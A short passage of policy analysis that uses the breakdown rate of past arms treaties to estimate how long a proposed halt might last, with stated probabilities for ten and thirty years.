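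The treaty record gives some idea of how long a halt might last. At the authors' rate of breakdown, a halt would have a 52 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 14 per cent chance of lasting thirty (0.52^3). At the rate of the five treaties in the table, the chances are about 64 and 26 per cent. Unless its supporters can make a halt much more durable than past arms agreements, they need a plan for using the first ten years well.
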